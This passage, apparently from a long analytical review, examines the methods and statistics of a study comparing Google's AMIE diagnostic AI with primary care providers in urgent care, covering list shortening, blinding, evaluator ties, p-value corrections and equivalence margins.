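Brodeur and colleagues don't report how long the PCPs' lists were, so the actual loss is unknown. If the PCPs had named one condition in a third of cases, two in another third and three in the rest, AMIE's shortened lists would have contained the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time instead of 90%. That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes AMIE was equally accurate whatever the length of the PCP's list. A PCP is more likely to write down a single diagnosis when the problem is obvious, and AMIE's first entry is most likely to be right in those cases.

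Shortening the lists did little harm in the earlier experiment by McDuff and colleagues, but the internists' lists there typically had six entries. In the urgent care study, cutting AMIE's lists to six entries would have removed only three of its matches. The loss becomes large only when lists are very short, and a quick chart entry could easily name just one or two conditions.

Shortening AMIE's list can also help AMIE, because it removes the least likely entries, which an evaluator might have criticized as far-fetched. When the PCP's list was longer, it was shortened instead.

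The researchers had good reason to shorten the lists, since a list of seven conditions next to a list of two would have immediately shown which came from AMIE. But the paper reports ratings only for the shortened lists. A second group of evaluators could have rated the full lists, even without effective blinding, and comparing the two sets of ratings would have given some idea of how much shortening the lists affected them.

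### How faithful the rewritten answers were

The study team checked whether Gemini had altered the medical content. For 30 cases, they compared the rewritten AMIE and PCP outputs with the originals and flagged any clinically significant differences.

| Clinically significant difference | AMIE's outputs (of 30) | PCPs' outputs (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini added information | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini changed information | 2 | 0 |
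| Gemini removed information | 0 | 0 |

If the three flags concern three different outputs, Gemini altered one in ten of AMIE's answers in a way that mattered medically. That rate would affect about ten of the 98 cases. The paper doesn't describe the three alterations, so they could have made AMIE's answers look better or worse. It also doesn't mention whether anyone corrected them before the evaluators saw them.

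Three flags among AMIE's outputs and none among the PCPs' is weak evidence that Gemini altered AMIE's answers more often. If Gemini were equally likely to alter either side's answers, three flagged outputs would all fall on the same side about a quarter of the time. The 30 PCP outputs checked had no problems, but the other 68 may have had some, and the true rate for PCP outputs could be as high as about one in ten.

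The zeros are a little surprising, because expanding a terse note to fill the template's six steps should often mean adding something, and condensing a long plan to six should often mean leaving something out. Perhaps the originals were closer to the template than those in the invented case, or Gemini was good at splitting and merging steps. The team may also have noticed small changes and judged them medically unimportant, but such changes could still affect a rating. For example, the sentence about holding off on tests wouldn't change the woman's treatment, but it might raise her PCP's score for cost-effectiveness.

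The main text of the paper describes this check as a manual audit of 270 outputs, but the table in the appendix covers only 60, with 30 from each side. Counting judgments instead of outputs doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because 60 outputs judged on three criteria make 180 judgments. The team may have checked more outputs than the table includes, but the paper doesn't explain the larger number.

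The difference affects how much reassurance the check can offer. The study had 392 answers, counting each side's list and plan separately in each of the 98 cases. An audit of 270 would have covered most of them, while 60 would be a modest sample. Results are available only for the 60. The main text's claim that the audit "ensured semantic integrity", meaning that the answers kept their meaning, is stronger than the table supports.

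### How often the evaluators guessed the source

To test the disguise, the researchers asked the evaluators to guess which answers came from AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues report that the evaluators made a guess in 84% of the 98 cases (about 82) and guessed correctly in 59% of all cases (about 58).

| Result | Cases | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 58 | 59% |
| Wrong guess | 24 | 24% |
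| No guess | 16 | 16% |

The 59% should be compared with about 42%, rather than 50%, because it counts the 16 cases without a guess as failures. Coin flips in the other 82 cases would have produced about 41 correct guesses, or 42% of all 98 cases. That is well below the paper's 95% confidence interval for the 59%, which runs from 49% to 69%.

The share of guesses that were correct is a clearer measure. It was 58 of 82, or 71% (95% confidence interval 61% to 81%, calculated with the same formula as the accuracy figures). The chance of getting at least 58 right by guessing at random is well below one in a thousand. The evaluators were often wrong or unsure, but they clearly had some idea of which answers were AMIE's.

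A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the evaluators knew. Suppose they recognized AMIE with certainty in some of the cases where they gave a guess, and guessed at random in the others. To get 58 right and 24 wrong, they would need to have recognized it in 34 cases and guessed at random in 48, getting half of those right. On that model, the disguise failed completely in about a third of the 98 cases and worked completely in the rest. Real evaluators would more often have had a hunch than certainty, so the disguise probably failed only partly, but in more than 34 cases.

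### How three guesses became one

With three evaluators per case, there should have been up to 294 individual responses. The paper gives one result for each of the 98 cases and doesn't explain how the researchers combined the evaluators' responses. For the ratings in general, they used the median, which is the middle of the three scores. If they did the same with the guesses, the result for each case would usually be whatever at least two evaluators chose.

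Combining guesses in this way tends to exaggerate how well each person can tell the difference. If each evaluator is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. So if the researchers used a majority that was right 71% of the time, a typical evaluator may have been right only about 64% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores evaluators who declined to guess, and evaluators who rely on the same clues aren't independent.

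The combined figure also doesn't show how often each evaluator recognized AMIE. One might have recognized it almost every time while the others guessed, or all three might have done slightly better than chance. This matters because using the median would largely protect the ratings from one biased evaluator who could recognize AMIE, but not from a bias that two of the three shared.

The result also doesn't separate lists from plans. The shortened lists may have been almost impossible to tell apart, while the plans were fairly easy. If so, the ratings of the lists would be more trustworthy than the overall guessing rate suggests.

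### What could have given AMIE away

Even after the lists were rewritten, evaluators could have identified AMIE's list by comparing both lists with AMIE's chat with the same patient. The same evaluators rated the quality of that chat, and AMIE presented its possible diagnoses near the end of it. The paper doesn't describe removing those diagnoses before the evaluators read the chat. Still, if they had routinely made this comparison, they would probably have identified AMIE's list correctly more than 71% of the time.

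The evaluators may also have guessed the source of a plan from its quality. An evaluator who believes that chatbots are thorough but impractical will tend to attribute the less practical plan to AMIE. Since the PCPs' plans scored higher for practicality, this approach would have produced more right guesses than wrong ones even if the disguise had removed every trace of style. A guessing rate above chance therefore doesn't prove that the rewriting was done badly.

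The evaluators correctly guessed which answers came from AMIE in 71% of the cases where they made a guess, so "partial" would be a more accurate description of the blinding than "robust", the word Brodeur and colleagues use. They emphasize that the rate of correct guesses across all cases was "only 59%" and suggest the method as a model for future clinical trials. The procedure was much better than showing the evaluators the original answers, and in 40 of the 98 cases the evaluators either guessed wrong or didn't guess.

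### How partial blinding could affect the ratings

Correctly guessing which answers came from AMIE distorts the comparison only if it leads an evaluator to score those answers differently. The study didn't measure whether the evaluators had such a bias or which side it would have favored.

If the evaluators recognized AMIE in 34 cases, as in the simple model, and scored it half a point lower on the five-point scale in each, its average over all 98 cases would fall by about 0.17 points. AMIE's and the PCPs' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points on every question, so a bias of that size could create part of a gap between them, or could just as easily hide one if it favored AMIE.

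Bias might also affect some questions more than others. An evaluator who expects a chatbot to order unnecessary tests could look harder for them in a plan that seems to be AMIE's, and score the plan lower for cost-effectiveness but not for safety. The PCPs' advantage in cost-effectiveness would then come partly from the evaluators' expectations. The template could have had the opposite effect if it removed or obscured any of AMIE's excess tests, since AMIE's plans would then have looked more economical than they were.

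The paper doesn't report a comparison of AMIE's ratings in the cases where the evaluators guessed the source correctly, guessed wrongly and didn't guess. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret. If evaluators assume that the better plan is the PCP's, AMIE will score worse in the cases they guess correctly, even if knowing the source doesn't affect anyone's scores.

An experiment with false labels would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show evaluators the same plan, telling a random half that a chatbot wrote it and the other half that a physician did. Any consistent difference in the scores would then come from the label.

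## Who rated the answers, and how the ratings were tested

The evaluators could partly tell which answers were AMIE's, so any stake they had in the result could have affected their scores. All eight were board-certified internists and, judging by their initials, also study authors. Three were assigned to each case, so each evaluator would have rated about 37 of the 98 cases if they shared the work evenly.

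Brodeur and colleagues identify the evaluators only by initials, and each set matches a name in the author list. Six worked at Beth Israel Deaconess, one at its parent health system and one at Massachusetts General Hospital. (The initials JL fit two authors, one at Beth Israel Deaconess and one at Google. The evaluator was presumably the one at the hospital.)

### Ties to Google and to the clinic

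Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Of the paper's 47 authors, 31 worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind, and according to the disclosure, Alphabet employees may own its stock. The evaluators don't seem to have worked at Google, but their names are on the study, and a good result for AMIE would bring the study more attention.

Adam Rodman, the senior author, spent part of the study period as a visiting researcher at Google. He wasn't an evaluator, but he sat on the chart-review panel, which extracted the PCPs' answers from the charts and so influenced what the evaluators read.

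Most of the evaluators also worked at the same hospital as the PCPs, and physicians tend to find their own institution's practices sensible. AMIE had no information about those practices, so this tendency could have lowered its ratings even with perfect blinding.

Some evaluators had also supervised patients' chats with AMIE, though the paper doesn't give the number. None of them rated a case they had supervised, but they could have learned AMIE's habits from other patients' chats. In interviews after the study, supervisors called AMIE thorough, compared it to a resident and mentioned that its lists could be broad in complex cases. Knowing these traits could have helped the evaluators recognize its answers.

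Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe the evaluators as a separate group who were "not involved with urgent care consultations". This fits the paper, since supervising a chat is different from treating the patient, but readers could easily take it to mean the evaluators were outsiders.

The evaluators rated AMIE's conversations higher than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, such as how empathetic AMIE was. The evaluators knew they were rating an AI, because this exercise covered only AMIE's chats. The gap is weak evidence that they were biased in AMIE's favor, because physicians and patients often disagree about how well a consultation went.

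### What insiders could judge better

The main advantage of a rater from the hospital is knowing the clinic. One question was how practical a plan was "given the context of our health system". A physician at the hospital knows roughly how long a patient would wait for a breathing test and whether a four-week follow-up appointment is realistic, while an outsider would have to guess.

In Google's first study with actors, 23 specialists from India, North America and the UK rated the answers, according to the preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024). They were a broader range of raters than the urgent care study had, but each case was rated by only one specialist, whom the researchers matched to it by specialty and region.

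Insiders were a reasonable choice for judging practicality and, to some extent, cost, but an internist from another city could have rated a list of diagnoses about as well. The safeguards (disguised answers, random order, three evaluators per case and the rule about supervised chats) offer less protection against a preference that most of the group shared. If a few internists from elsewhere had also rated a sample of the cases, their ratings would have given some idea of whether the group had such a preference.

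### The seven questions

The evaluators first rated each side's answers separately on five questions. The table paraphrases the descriptions of the lowest and highest scores. The published rubric doesn't describe the scores in between.

| Question | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | The list is poor and leaves out the correct diagnosis | The list is sensible and includes the correct diagnosis |
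| Appropriateness of the plan | It doesn't suit the visit and probably won't address the patient's concerns | It suits the visit completely and probably will address them |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | It uses far too many resources for this stage of care | It balances the patient's concerns well against the cost |
| Practicality of the plan | It would be very hard to carry out in the local health system | It would be easy to carry out there |
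| Safety of the plan | It would probably cause avoidable harm | It has no chance of causing avoidable harm |

They then compared the two sides directly, once for the lists and once for the plans, using five options: A much better, A slightly better, equal, B slightly better or B much better. They gave an overall verdict on the plans only in the side-by-side comparison. The pointwise questions covered four separate qualities, and a plan could do well on safety and badly on cost.

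The scale for the differential diagnosis covers both whether the list is sensible and whether it includes the correct diagnosis. Neither end of the scale fits a list that meets only one of these criteria, such as a sensible list that misses the correct diagnosis, so evaluators had to decide for themselves whether to give it a 2, a 3 or a 4.

They also needed some idea of the correct diagnosis, but Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether anyone told them. The two physicians who scored AMIE's accuracy had the panel's final diagnosis, and the specialists in the first actor study received the correct answer with each script.

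If the evaluators also had the reference diagnosis, the PCPs gained an advantage in the 35 cases where it was their own presumptive diagnosis. If the evaluators didn't have it, they judged answers against whatever diagnosis each of them thought most likely, perhaps after reading AMIE's chat with the patient. A PCP who had diagnosed a torn tendon by examining the patient's shoulder might then have lost points because nothing in the chat suggested a tear.

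### A different rubric from the registered one

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center originally planned to use a rubric called Management Reasoning Empirical Key Features (MXEKF) to compare AMIE's management plan with the final plan, according to its registry entry, *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*.

Google's researchers had developed MXEKF for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), in which actors playing patients had three visits each. The rubric covers ten features of good management reasoning, including weighing several defensible options, sharing decisions with the patient and adjusting the plan over time. Replacing it made sense because raters can look for these features in a series of conversations but would have trouble finding them in a disguised plan of six short steps.

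Brodeur and colleagues don't explain the change. Switching measures after registration can be a warning sign because it lets researchers pick questions that favor their product. That seems unlikely here, since the new questions included cost-effectiveness and practicality, and AMIE did significantly worse on both.

### From three scores to one

For each question and each case, the researchers took the median of the three evaluators' scores. Suppose three evaluators rate the appropriateness of the two plans for the woman with the cough:

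| | AMIE's plan | PCP's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Evaluator 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

Evaluators 1 and 2 prefer AMIE's plan, perhaps because it tells her when to seek emergency care, but Evaluator 2 marks more harshly. Evaluator 3 sees no reason for three tests and prefers the PCP's plan. The PCP's median score is one point higher, even though two of the three evaluators scored AMIE higher. This can happen because the researchers took each side's median separately, without tracking which evaluator gave which score.

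Such reversals are probably uncommon. More often, the median hides how much the evaluators disagreed, since scores of 4, 4 and 4 have the same median as 2, 4 and 5. It can also hide a single low score, which may be a mistake but may also come from the only evaluator who noticed a safety problem. If two evaluators give a plan 5 for safety and the third gives it 1 after spotting a dangerous drug interaction, the median is still 5.

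Taking the median also shifts results toward the top of the scale when most scores are high. If each evaluator independently gave a 5 in 80% of cases, the median would be 5 in about 90% of them. Many cases would then tie at 5, including some in which one evaluator had seen a real difference between the plans.

### Whether the evaluators agreed with each other

The paper reports only medians, with no measure of how closely the three evaluators agreed. The TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist, which Brodeur and colleagues followed, includes an item for this measure when assessment is subjective. Their completed checklist lists four pages of the paper for that item, but those pages contain no measure of agreement.

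How much physicians agree can depend on what they are rating. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether language models had answered medical questions correctly. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time on average. Their average kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, scoring 0.21 on a similar measure. Agreement about how practical a plan is probably falls between the two, since practicality depends more on opinion than correctness does.

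*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared AI models' answers with doctors' and had five experts rate both. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when differences in the scores come from the answers and not from the raters. For prescriptions, the average of the five experts' scores had a reliability of 0.90 when they rated the AI models and 0.67 when they rated the doctors. With three raters instead of five, these would fall to about 0.85 and 0.55 under the standard formula. The gap may partly exist because the AI models' answers varied more in quality, since raters agree more easily when some answers are plainly worse than others.

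Disagreement among the evaluators would make a real difference between AMIE and the PCPs harder to detect, though it wouldn't by itself favor either. A finding of no significant difference is therefore less informative if the evaluators often disagreed, and readers of the AMIE paper can't tell whether they did.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

To test whether one side's scores were higher, the researchers compared the two medians within each case. This pairing is useful because some cases are harder than others, and each plan competes only with the other plan for the same patient. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits ratings because it doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. Here is how it works on eight invented cases:

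| Case | AMIE | PCP | Difference (PCP − AMIE) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 2.5 |

The usual version of the test drops the two ties and ranks the other six differences by size, ignoring their signs. Four cases differ by one point, so they share ranks 1 to 4 and each gets the average, 2.5. The ranks of the five cases that favor the PCP add up to 18.5, and the one case that favors AMIE has a rank of 2.5.

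If neither side were better, each of the six differences would be equally likely to go either way. That gives 64 possible outcomes, and 10 of them are at least as lopsided as 18.5 to 2.5 in either direction, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.16. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result isn't statistically significant. If case 4 had also favored the PCP by a point, only 2 of the 64 outcomes would be as lopsided, and p would be 0.03.

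The test allows for chance in which patients took part, but not in who rated the answers. The same eight people scored all 98 cases. If they happened to be unusually strict about cost, that would affect the scores in every case, and the test would treat the effect as a real difference between the plans. A small p-value means that these evaluators would probably reach a similar result with another set of similar patients, but eight different evaluators might not.

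The researchers applied this test only to the five pointwise questions. For the side-by-side questions, they reported how often the evaluators preferred each side, with confidence intervals.

### The Bonferroni correction

Testing five questions instead of one makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If AMIE and the PCPs were equally good in every respect, and the five tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

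The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. With five tests, an uncorrected p of 0.03 becomes 0.15 and no longer counts as significant. A result stays below 0.05 after correction only if its uncorrected p is below 0.01.

The paper's methods section describes the correction, but the results section lists p-values without labeling them as corrected. The p-value of 1.0 for safety suggests that they are, because the correction raises any original value of 0.2 or more to 1.0. The uncorrected test gives 1.0 only when the ranks on the two sides balance almost exactly.

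The practicality scores confirm this. The PCPs' plans had a median of 5 in 91 cases and 4 in the other seven. The medians for AMIE's plans were 73 fives, 19 fours, 4 threes and 2 twos. The paper doesn't show which scores belonged to the same patient, but the evidence favoring the PCPs would be weakest if all seven of their fours came in cases where AMIE scored 5. Even then, the uncorrected p would be only about 0.0007. The printed value of 0.003 is too high to be uncorrected and matches 0.0007 multiplied by five.

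Dividing the printed values by five gives the approximate originals:

| Question | Printed p | Approximate p before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Appropriateness | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| Practicality | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| Safety | 1.0 | 0.2 or more |

The two significant differences, in cost-effectiveness and practicality, would remain significant under almost any correction. The result for appropriateness depends more on the correction. Its uncorrected p-value was about 0.02 (between 0.01 and 0.03, allowing for rounding), in the PCPs' favor. If the researchers had tested only appropriateness, they would have reported that the PCPs' plans were significantly more appropriate.

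Bonferroni is a strict correction, and Google's researchers have used a more lenient one in other AMIE studies. The first actor study controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), which tested AMIE over video, did the same with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For five p-values, this method multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 5/2 and the third by 5/3, with a small adjustment to keep the results in order. Appropriateness has the third-smallest p-value, so its corrected value would be about 0.03 instead of 0.1, and the PCPs would probably have had a significant advantage on three of the five questions.

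## How the lists of possible diagnoses were rated

In 67 of the 98 cases, the clinical evaluators judged AMIE's and the PCP's lists of diagnoses to be equally good. In the rest, they preferred the PCP's list more often (18 cases) than AMIE's (13 cases). Brodeur and colleagues use the word "similar", which is a fair summary of these ratings, but the study was too small to establish that AMIE's lists were as good as the PCPs'.

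### The ratings

The evaluators compared the shortened, rewritten lists side by side. These are the median verdicts of the three evaluators on each case:

| Verdict | Cases (of 98) |
|---|---|
| PCP's list much better | 9 |
| PCP's list slightly better | 9 |
| Equal quality | 67 |
| AMIE's list slightly better | 11 |
| AMIE's list much better | 2 |

Slight preferences split almost evenly. The PCPs' lead comes from the strong preferences, which favored them 9 to 2. If each of those 11 cases had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real difference, and it is weaker still because nobody planned to look at strong preferences separately before seeing the results.

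The paper doesn't describe the 11 cases, so readers can't tell whether better questions would have helped AMIE in its nine heavy losses. They would have helped if AMIE had neglected to ask something obvious, but not much if the cases were mostly injuries that a PCP could examine by hand.

The evaluators also scored each list on its own, from 1 to 5:

| Score | AMIE's lists | PCPs' lists |
|---|---|---|
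| 5 | 59 | 66 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4.38 | 4.54 |

AMIE and the PCPs both did well, with average scores only 0.16 points apart. The gap is clearer among the weaker lists, as seventeen of AMIE's lists scored 3 or lower, compared with eight of the PCPs'. However, the PCPs had two of the three lists with the lowest score.

The number of weak lists may matter more than the average score, since a reader loses little when a list deserves a 4 instead of a 5. AMIE had 17 weak lists and the PCPs had 8. Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on how often both had weak lists for the same patient, which the paper doesn't report. If that never happened, the p-value would be about 0.11. If AMIE's list was also weak for all eight patients whose PCP lists were weak, AMIE alone would have done badly in nine cases and the PCPs alone in none,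 and the p-value would be 0.004. The cutoff of 3 was also chosen after seeing the scores, so even a p-value of 0.004 would be little more than a reason to look again in a new study.

Some of AMIE's low scores may come from the shortening, which could remove a correct diagnosis before the evaluators saw the list.

### What the p-value of 0.6 means

Brodeur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.6 for the difference between AMIE's and the physicians' scores. If there were no real difference, a result at least as uneven as this one would occur about 60% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the lists were equally good, because its calculation assumes that there is no real difference.

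The p-value of 0.6 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it was corrected for testing five questions. The uncorrected value was about 0.12, so if AMIE and the PCPs produced equally good lists, about one study in eight would find a difference in scores at least this large.

The correction makes it harder to declare a difference, which is a sensible precaution when researchers hope to find one. In this study, a finding of no difference favored AMIE, and the correction made that finding more likely.

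A p-value also depends heavily on the number of patients. If the study had included 980 patients and the evaluators had preferred each side at the same rates as in the actual study, the PCPs would have won 180 comparisons and AMIE 130. The p-value would then be about 0.005, and the paper would have reported that the PCPs' lists were significantly better, even though the lists would be no better or worse than they are now.

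With only 98 patients, the study could have missed a real difference between AMIE and the PCPs. If the PCPs truly had a lead of ten percentage points in side-by-side comparisons, and ties were as common as they were here, a study of this size would detect that lead only about four times in ten.

### How large a difference the study could have missed

The side-by-side verdicts make it possible to work out a range of plausible differences. Give each case a value of +1 if the evaluators preferred the PCP's list, −1 if they preferred AMIE's and 0 for a tie. The average is the PCPs' lead:

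(18 − 13) / 98 = 0.051, or about 5 percentage points

The variance of these values is the share of cases with a preference minus the square of the lead:

31/98 − 0.051² = 0.314

With 98 cases, the standard error is √(0.314/98) = 0.057. The 95% confidence interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −6 to +16 points.

The data are compatible with anything from AMIE winning six more comparisons than the PCPs in every hundred patients to the PCPs winning 16 more. About 32 comparisons in every hundred had a winner, so a 16-point lead would mean the PCPs winning about 24 and AMIE about eight, which few people would call equal.

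The difference in pointwise scores is similarly uncertain. If AMIE's and the PCPs' scores for the same patient were unrelated, the interval for the difference in average scores would run from 0.08 points in AMIE's favor to 0.40 points in the PCPs' favor.

Brodeur and colleagues plot a separate confidence interval for how often the evaluators preferred each side. The standard formula gives intervals of about 11% to 26% for the PCPs and 7% to 20% for AMIE. Because these overlap, we can't tell with confidence which side the evaluators preferred more often, but the overlap doesn't establish that the two sides are equal.

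### What a test of equivalence would have needed

Researchers who want to show that a new method is as good as an old one usually run a non-inferiority test, which works like this:

1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, meaning the largest shortfall they would still accept.
2. They recruit enough patients to measure the difference more precisely than that margin.
3. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
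4. They claim non-inferiority only if even the unfavorable end of the interval falls short of the margin.

An equivalence test is similar but has a margin on both sides, so passing it also rules out the new method being much better. Both tests reverse the usual burden of proof. The researchers start by assuming that the new method is unacceptably worse, and a small, imprecise study doesn't give them enough evidence to reject that assumption.

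For AMIE's lists, the unfavorable end of the interval is a 16-point lead for the PCPs. The table shows how the result would have fared with different margins. The last column gives the number of patients a study would need to have an 80% chance of passing, if the two sides were truly equal and ties were as common as they were here. (The formula is 7.85 × 0.316 / *m*², where 0.316 is the share of cases with a preference and *m* is the margin.)

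| Margin | Would AMIE's lists have passed? | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No | about 990 |
| 10 points | No | about 250 |
| 15 points | No | about 110 |
| 20 points | Yes | about 60 |

A margin of 20 points would be very lenient, because AMIE could lose 26 of every 32 comparisons that had a winner and still be exactly at the limit.

A reasonable margin depends on what the list is for. A PCP who reads it as a reminder before seeing the patient can accept a somewhat weaker list, because the PCP will still make the diagnosis. If nobody checked the list, the margin would have to be much tighter. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, since afterwards they could pick one that the results satisfy.

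The study's registration sets no margin for equivalence or non-inferiority and doesn't mention comparing AMIE's lists with the PCPs'. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center registered the study as a pilot, with recruitment as the primary endpoint. The only outcome about diagnosis compares AMIE's list with the final diagnosis. A later copy in the trial directory Syfrah (2025), updated in April 2026 after the study had finished, has no margin either, and the paper's statistical methods include no equivalence or non-inferiority test.

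The head-to-head ratings were a good addition, because AMIE's score would have been hard to interpret without knowing how clinicians did on the same patients. The researchers also published the full counts, including those that favor the PCPs. But they didn't specify in advance how close AMIE and the PCPs had to be to count as similar.

### What the 67 ties mean

The simplest explanation for a tie is that the two lists were nearly the same. For a cold, a rash or a sore back, most competent clinicians would think of the same few conditions. Many PCPs were also able to read AMIE's list before the visit, which could have made their own lists more like it. Ties on easy cases are evidence that AMIE can handle those cases, but they provide little evidence of how it would compare with PCPs on difficult ones.

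Shortening the lists would have produced more ties. If a PCP wrote down a single diagnosis and AMIE ranked the same one first, the evaluators would have seen two identical lists. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were identical.

The scoring rubric has no criterion for where on the list the correct diagnosis should be, so the scores may also have hidden differences in order. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, both shortened lists could score 5, even though only the PCP's put the tablet first. The order matters a great deal for her treatment because a clinician who mainly suspects the cold might leave her on the tablet that is making her cough.

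With so many high scores, the pointwise scale could do little to distinguish AMIE's lists from the PCPs'. Since 59 of AMIE's lists and 66 of the PCPs' scored 5, both lists must have received the top score in at least 27 cases, and could have in as many as 59. If an evaluator gave one list a 5 and thought the other was slightly better, they could not score it any higher.

Some ties came from combining three verdicts into one. If one evaluator prefers AMIE's list, another prefers the PCP's and the third sees no difference, the median is "equal" even though two of the three saw a difference. Suppose each evaluator independently called the lists equal half the time and preferred each side a quarter of the time. The median would then be "equal" in about 69% of cases, close to the study's 68%. Evaluators reading the same lists would tend to agree more often than independent ones, so a typical evaluator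 probably saw a tie in between half and two-thirds of cases.

The five-option scale and the use of medians can't fully explain why so many pairs of lists were rated equal, because the same evaluators used the same options for the management plans and judged only 47 pairs equal. Either the lists really were more alike than the plans, or shortening the lists had left less to compare.

Ratings can also show a clear difference when many of them are ties. In 2025, Zeltzer and colleagues compared a different AI system's recommendations with those of physicians at Cedars-Sinai's urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes it as a retrospective study of 461 visits in which the software made its assessment before the patient saw a physician. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the recommendations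 were of equal quality in 67.9% of visits, the AI's were better in 20.8% and the physicians' were better in 11.3%.

The share of ties is almost the same as for AMIE's lists. But there were nearly five times as many patients, so the 95% interval around the AI's 9.5-point lead is narrow enough to exclude zero (roughly 4 to 15). Those raters judged recommendations, not lists of diagnoses, so the result doesn't directly apply to AMIE. It still illustrates that being rated equal in two-thirds of cases doesn't mean being equally good overall.

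Ties would be a particular problem in an equivalence test. Easy cases, short lists and coarse scales all make it harder to find a difference, which helps researchers who hope to show equivalence instead of working against them as it would in an ordinary study. One safeguard would be to mix some deliberately flawed lists in with the real ones, perhaps with the correct diagnosis replaced by an implausible one. If the evaluators consistently rated those lists lower, a tie between AMIE and a PCP would be much more convincing evidence of equivalence.

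### How the result was worded

The researchers describe the same result more confidently as the paper goes on. In the abstract, they write that the blinded ratings "suggested similar overall" quality, and they give the p-values. At the start of the discussion, they write that they "demonstrated" this similarity, and in the conclusion that AMIE and the PCPs "had similar overall quality". All three statements rest on the same 98 cases, and the abstract's wording fits them best. The researchers also state more exactly in the discussion that they found no significant difference.

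In Google's post about the study, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write that the evaluators rated the two sides "on par". That roughly describes the 67 tied cases, but most readers would think the study had found the two sides equal. The text description of the post's summary chart contains a stronger claim of "diagnostic accuracy comparable to primary care providers". The PCPs have no accuracy figure, so this claim seems to combine AMIE's 90% with the evaluators' separate ratings.

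*Conversational AI (AMIE) in Urgent Care* (2026), from the medical news site ReachMD, describes the quality of the lists more carefully. It reports "no statistically significant difference" and gives the p-value, although the takeaways at the end shorten this to "similar". But it merges the accuracy check with the ratings, describing the ratings as a comparison of AMIE's and the PCPs' answers with the finalized diagnosis in the chart. A reader could easily think that the PCPs had an accuracy score too.

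The headline and summary of the October article by Live Well News focus on the absence of safety stops and mention that the study had no comparison group. They may undersell the ratings a little, since the evaluators did compare AMIE with clinicians on the same patients, but they avoid claiming that AMIE diagnosed as well as doctors, which nobody tested.

The label "doctor-level" would be harder to defend than any of these, because the clinicians' lists came from residents and nurse practitioners as well as fully trained doctors, and the evaluators saw AMIE's lists only after the researchers had shortened most of them. The evaluators usually had no preference between AMIE's list and the clinician's, and when they did, they chose the clinician's slightly more often.

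## How the management plans were rated

In side-by-side comparisons of the management plans, the clinical evaluators preferred the PCP's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and judged the two equal in the other 47. They also scored the same plans on four questions, and the PCPs averaged higher on all four. The PCPs' leads in cost-effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant.

### The side-by-side verdicts

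As with the lists of diagnoses, each verdict is the median of three evaluators' choices.

| Verdict | Cases (of 98) |
|---|---|
| PCP's plan much better | 5 |
| PCP's plan slightly better | 21 |
| Equal quality | 47 |
| AMIE's plan slightly better | 20 |
| AMIE's plan much better | 5 |

The evaluators preferred one plan over the other in 51 cases, compared with 31 for the diagnosis lists, so the close result doesn't come mainly from ties. They chose AMIE's plan about as often as the PCP's. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam's description of the two sides as "on par" fits these ratings better than it fits those of the lists.

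The 95% confidence interval, calculated as for the lists, runs from a 13-point lead for AMIE to a 15-point lead for the PCPs, so the near-tie doesn't establish that the plans were equally good.

### The scores on the four questions

The table shows how many plans received each median score. No plan from AMIE or the physicians scored 1. The averages are calculated from the counts that Brodeur and colleagues published, and the p-values are the corrected ones from their paper.

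| Question | Plans | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Average | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | AMIE | 4 | 13 | 17 | 64 | 4.44 | 0.1 |
| | PCP | 0 | 6 | 18 | 74 | 4.69 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | AMIE | 4 | 11 | 17 | 66 | 4.48 | 0.004 |
| | PCP | 0 | 3 | 9 | 86 | 4.85 | |
| Practicality | AMIE | 2 | 4 | 19 | 73 | 4.66 | 0.003 |
| | PCP | 0 | 0 | 7 | 91 | 4.93 | |
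| Safety | AMIE | 2 | 5 | 5 | 86 | 4.79 | 1.0 |
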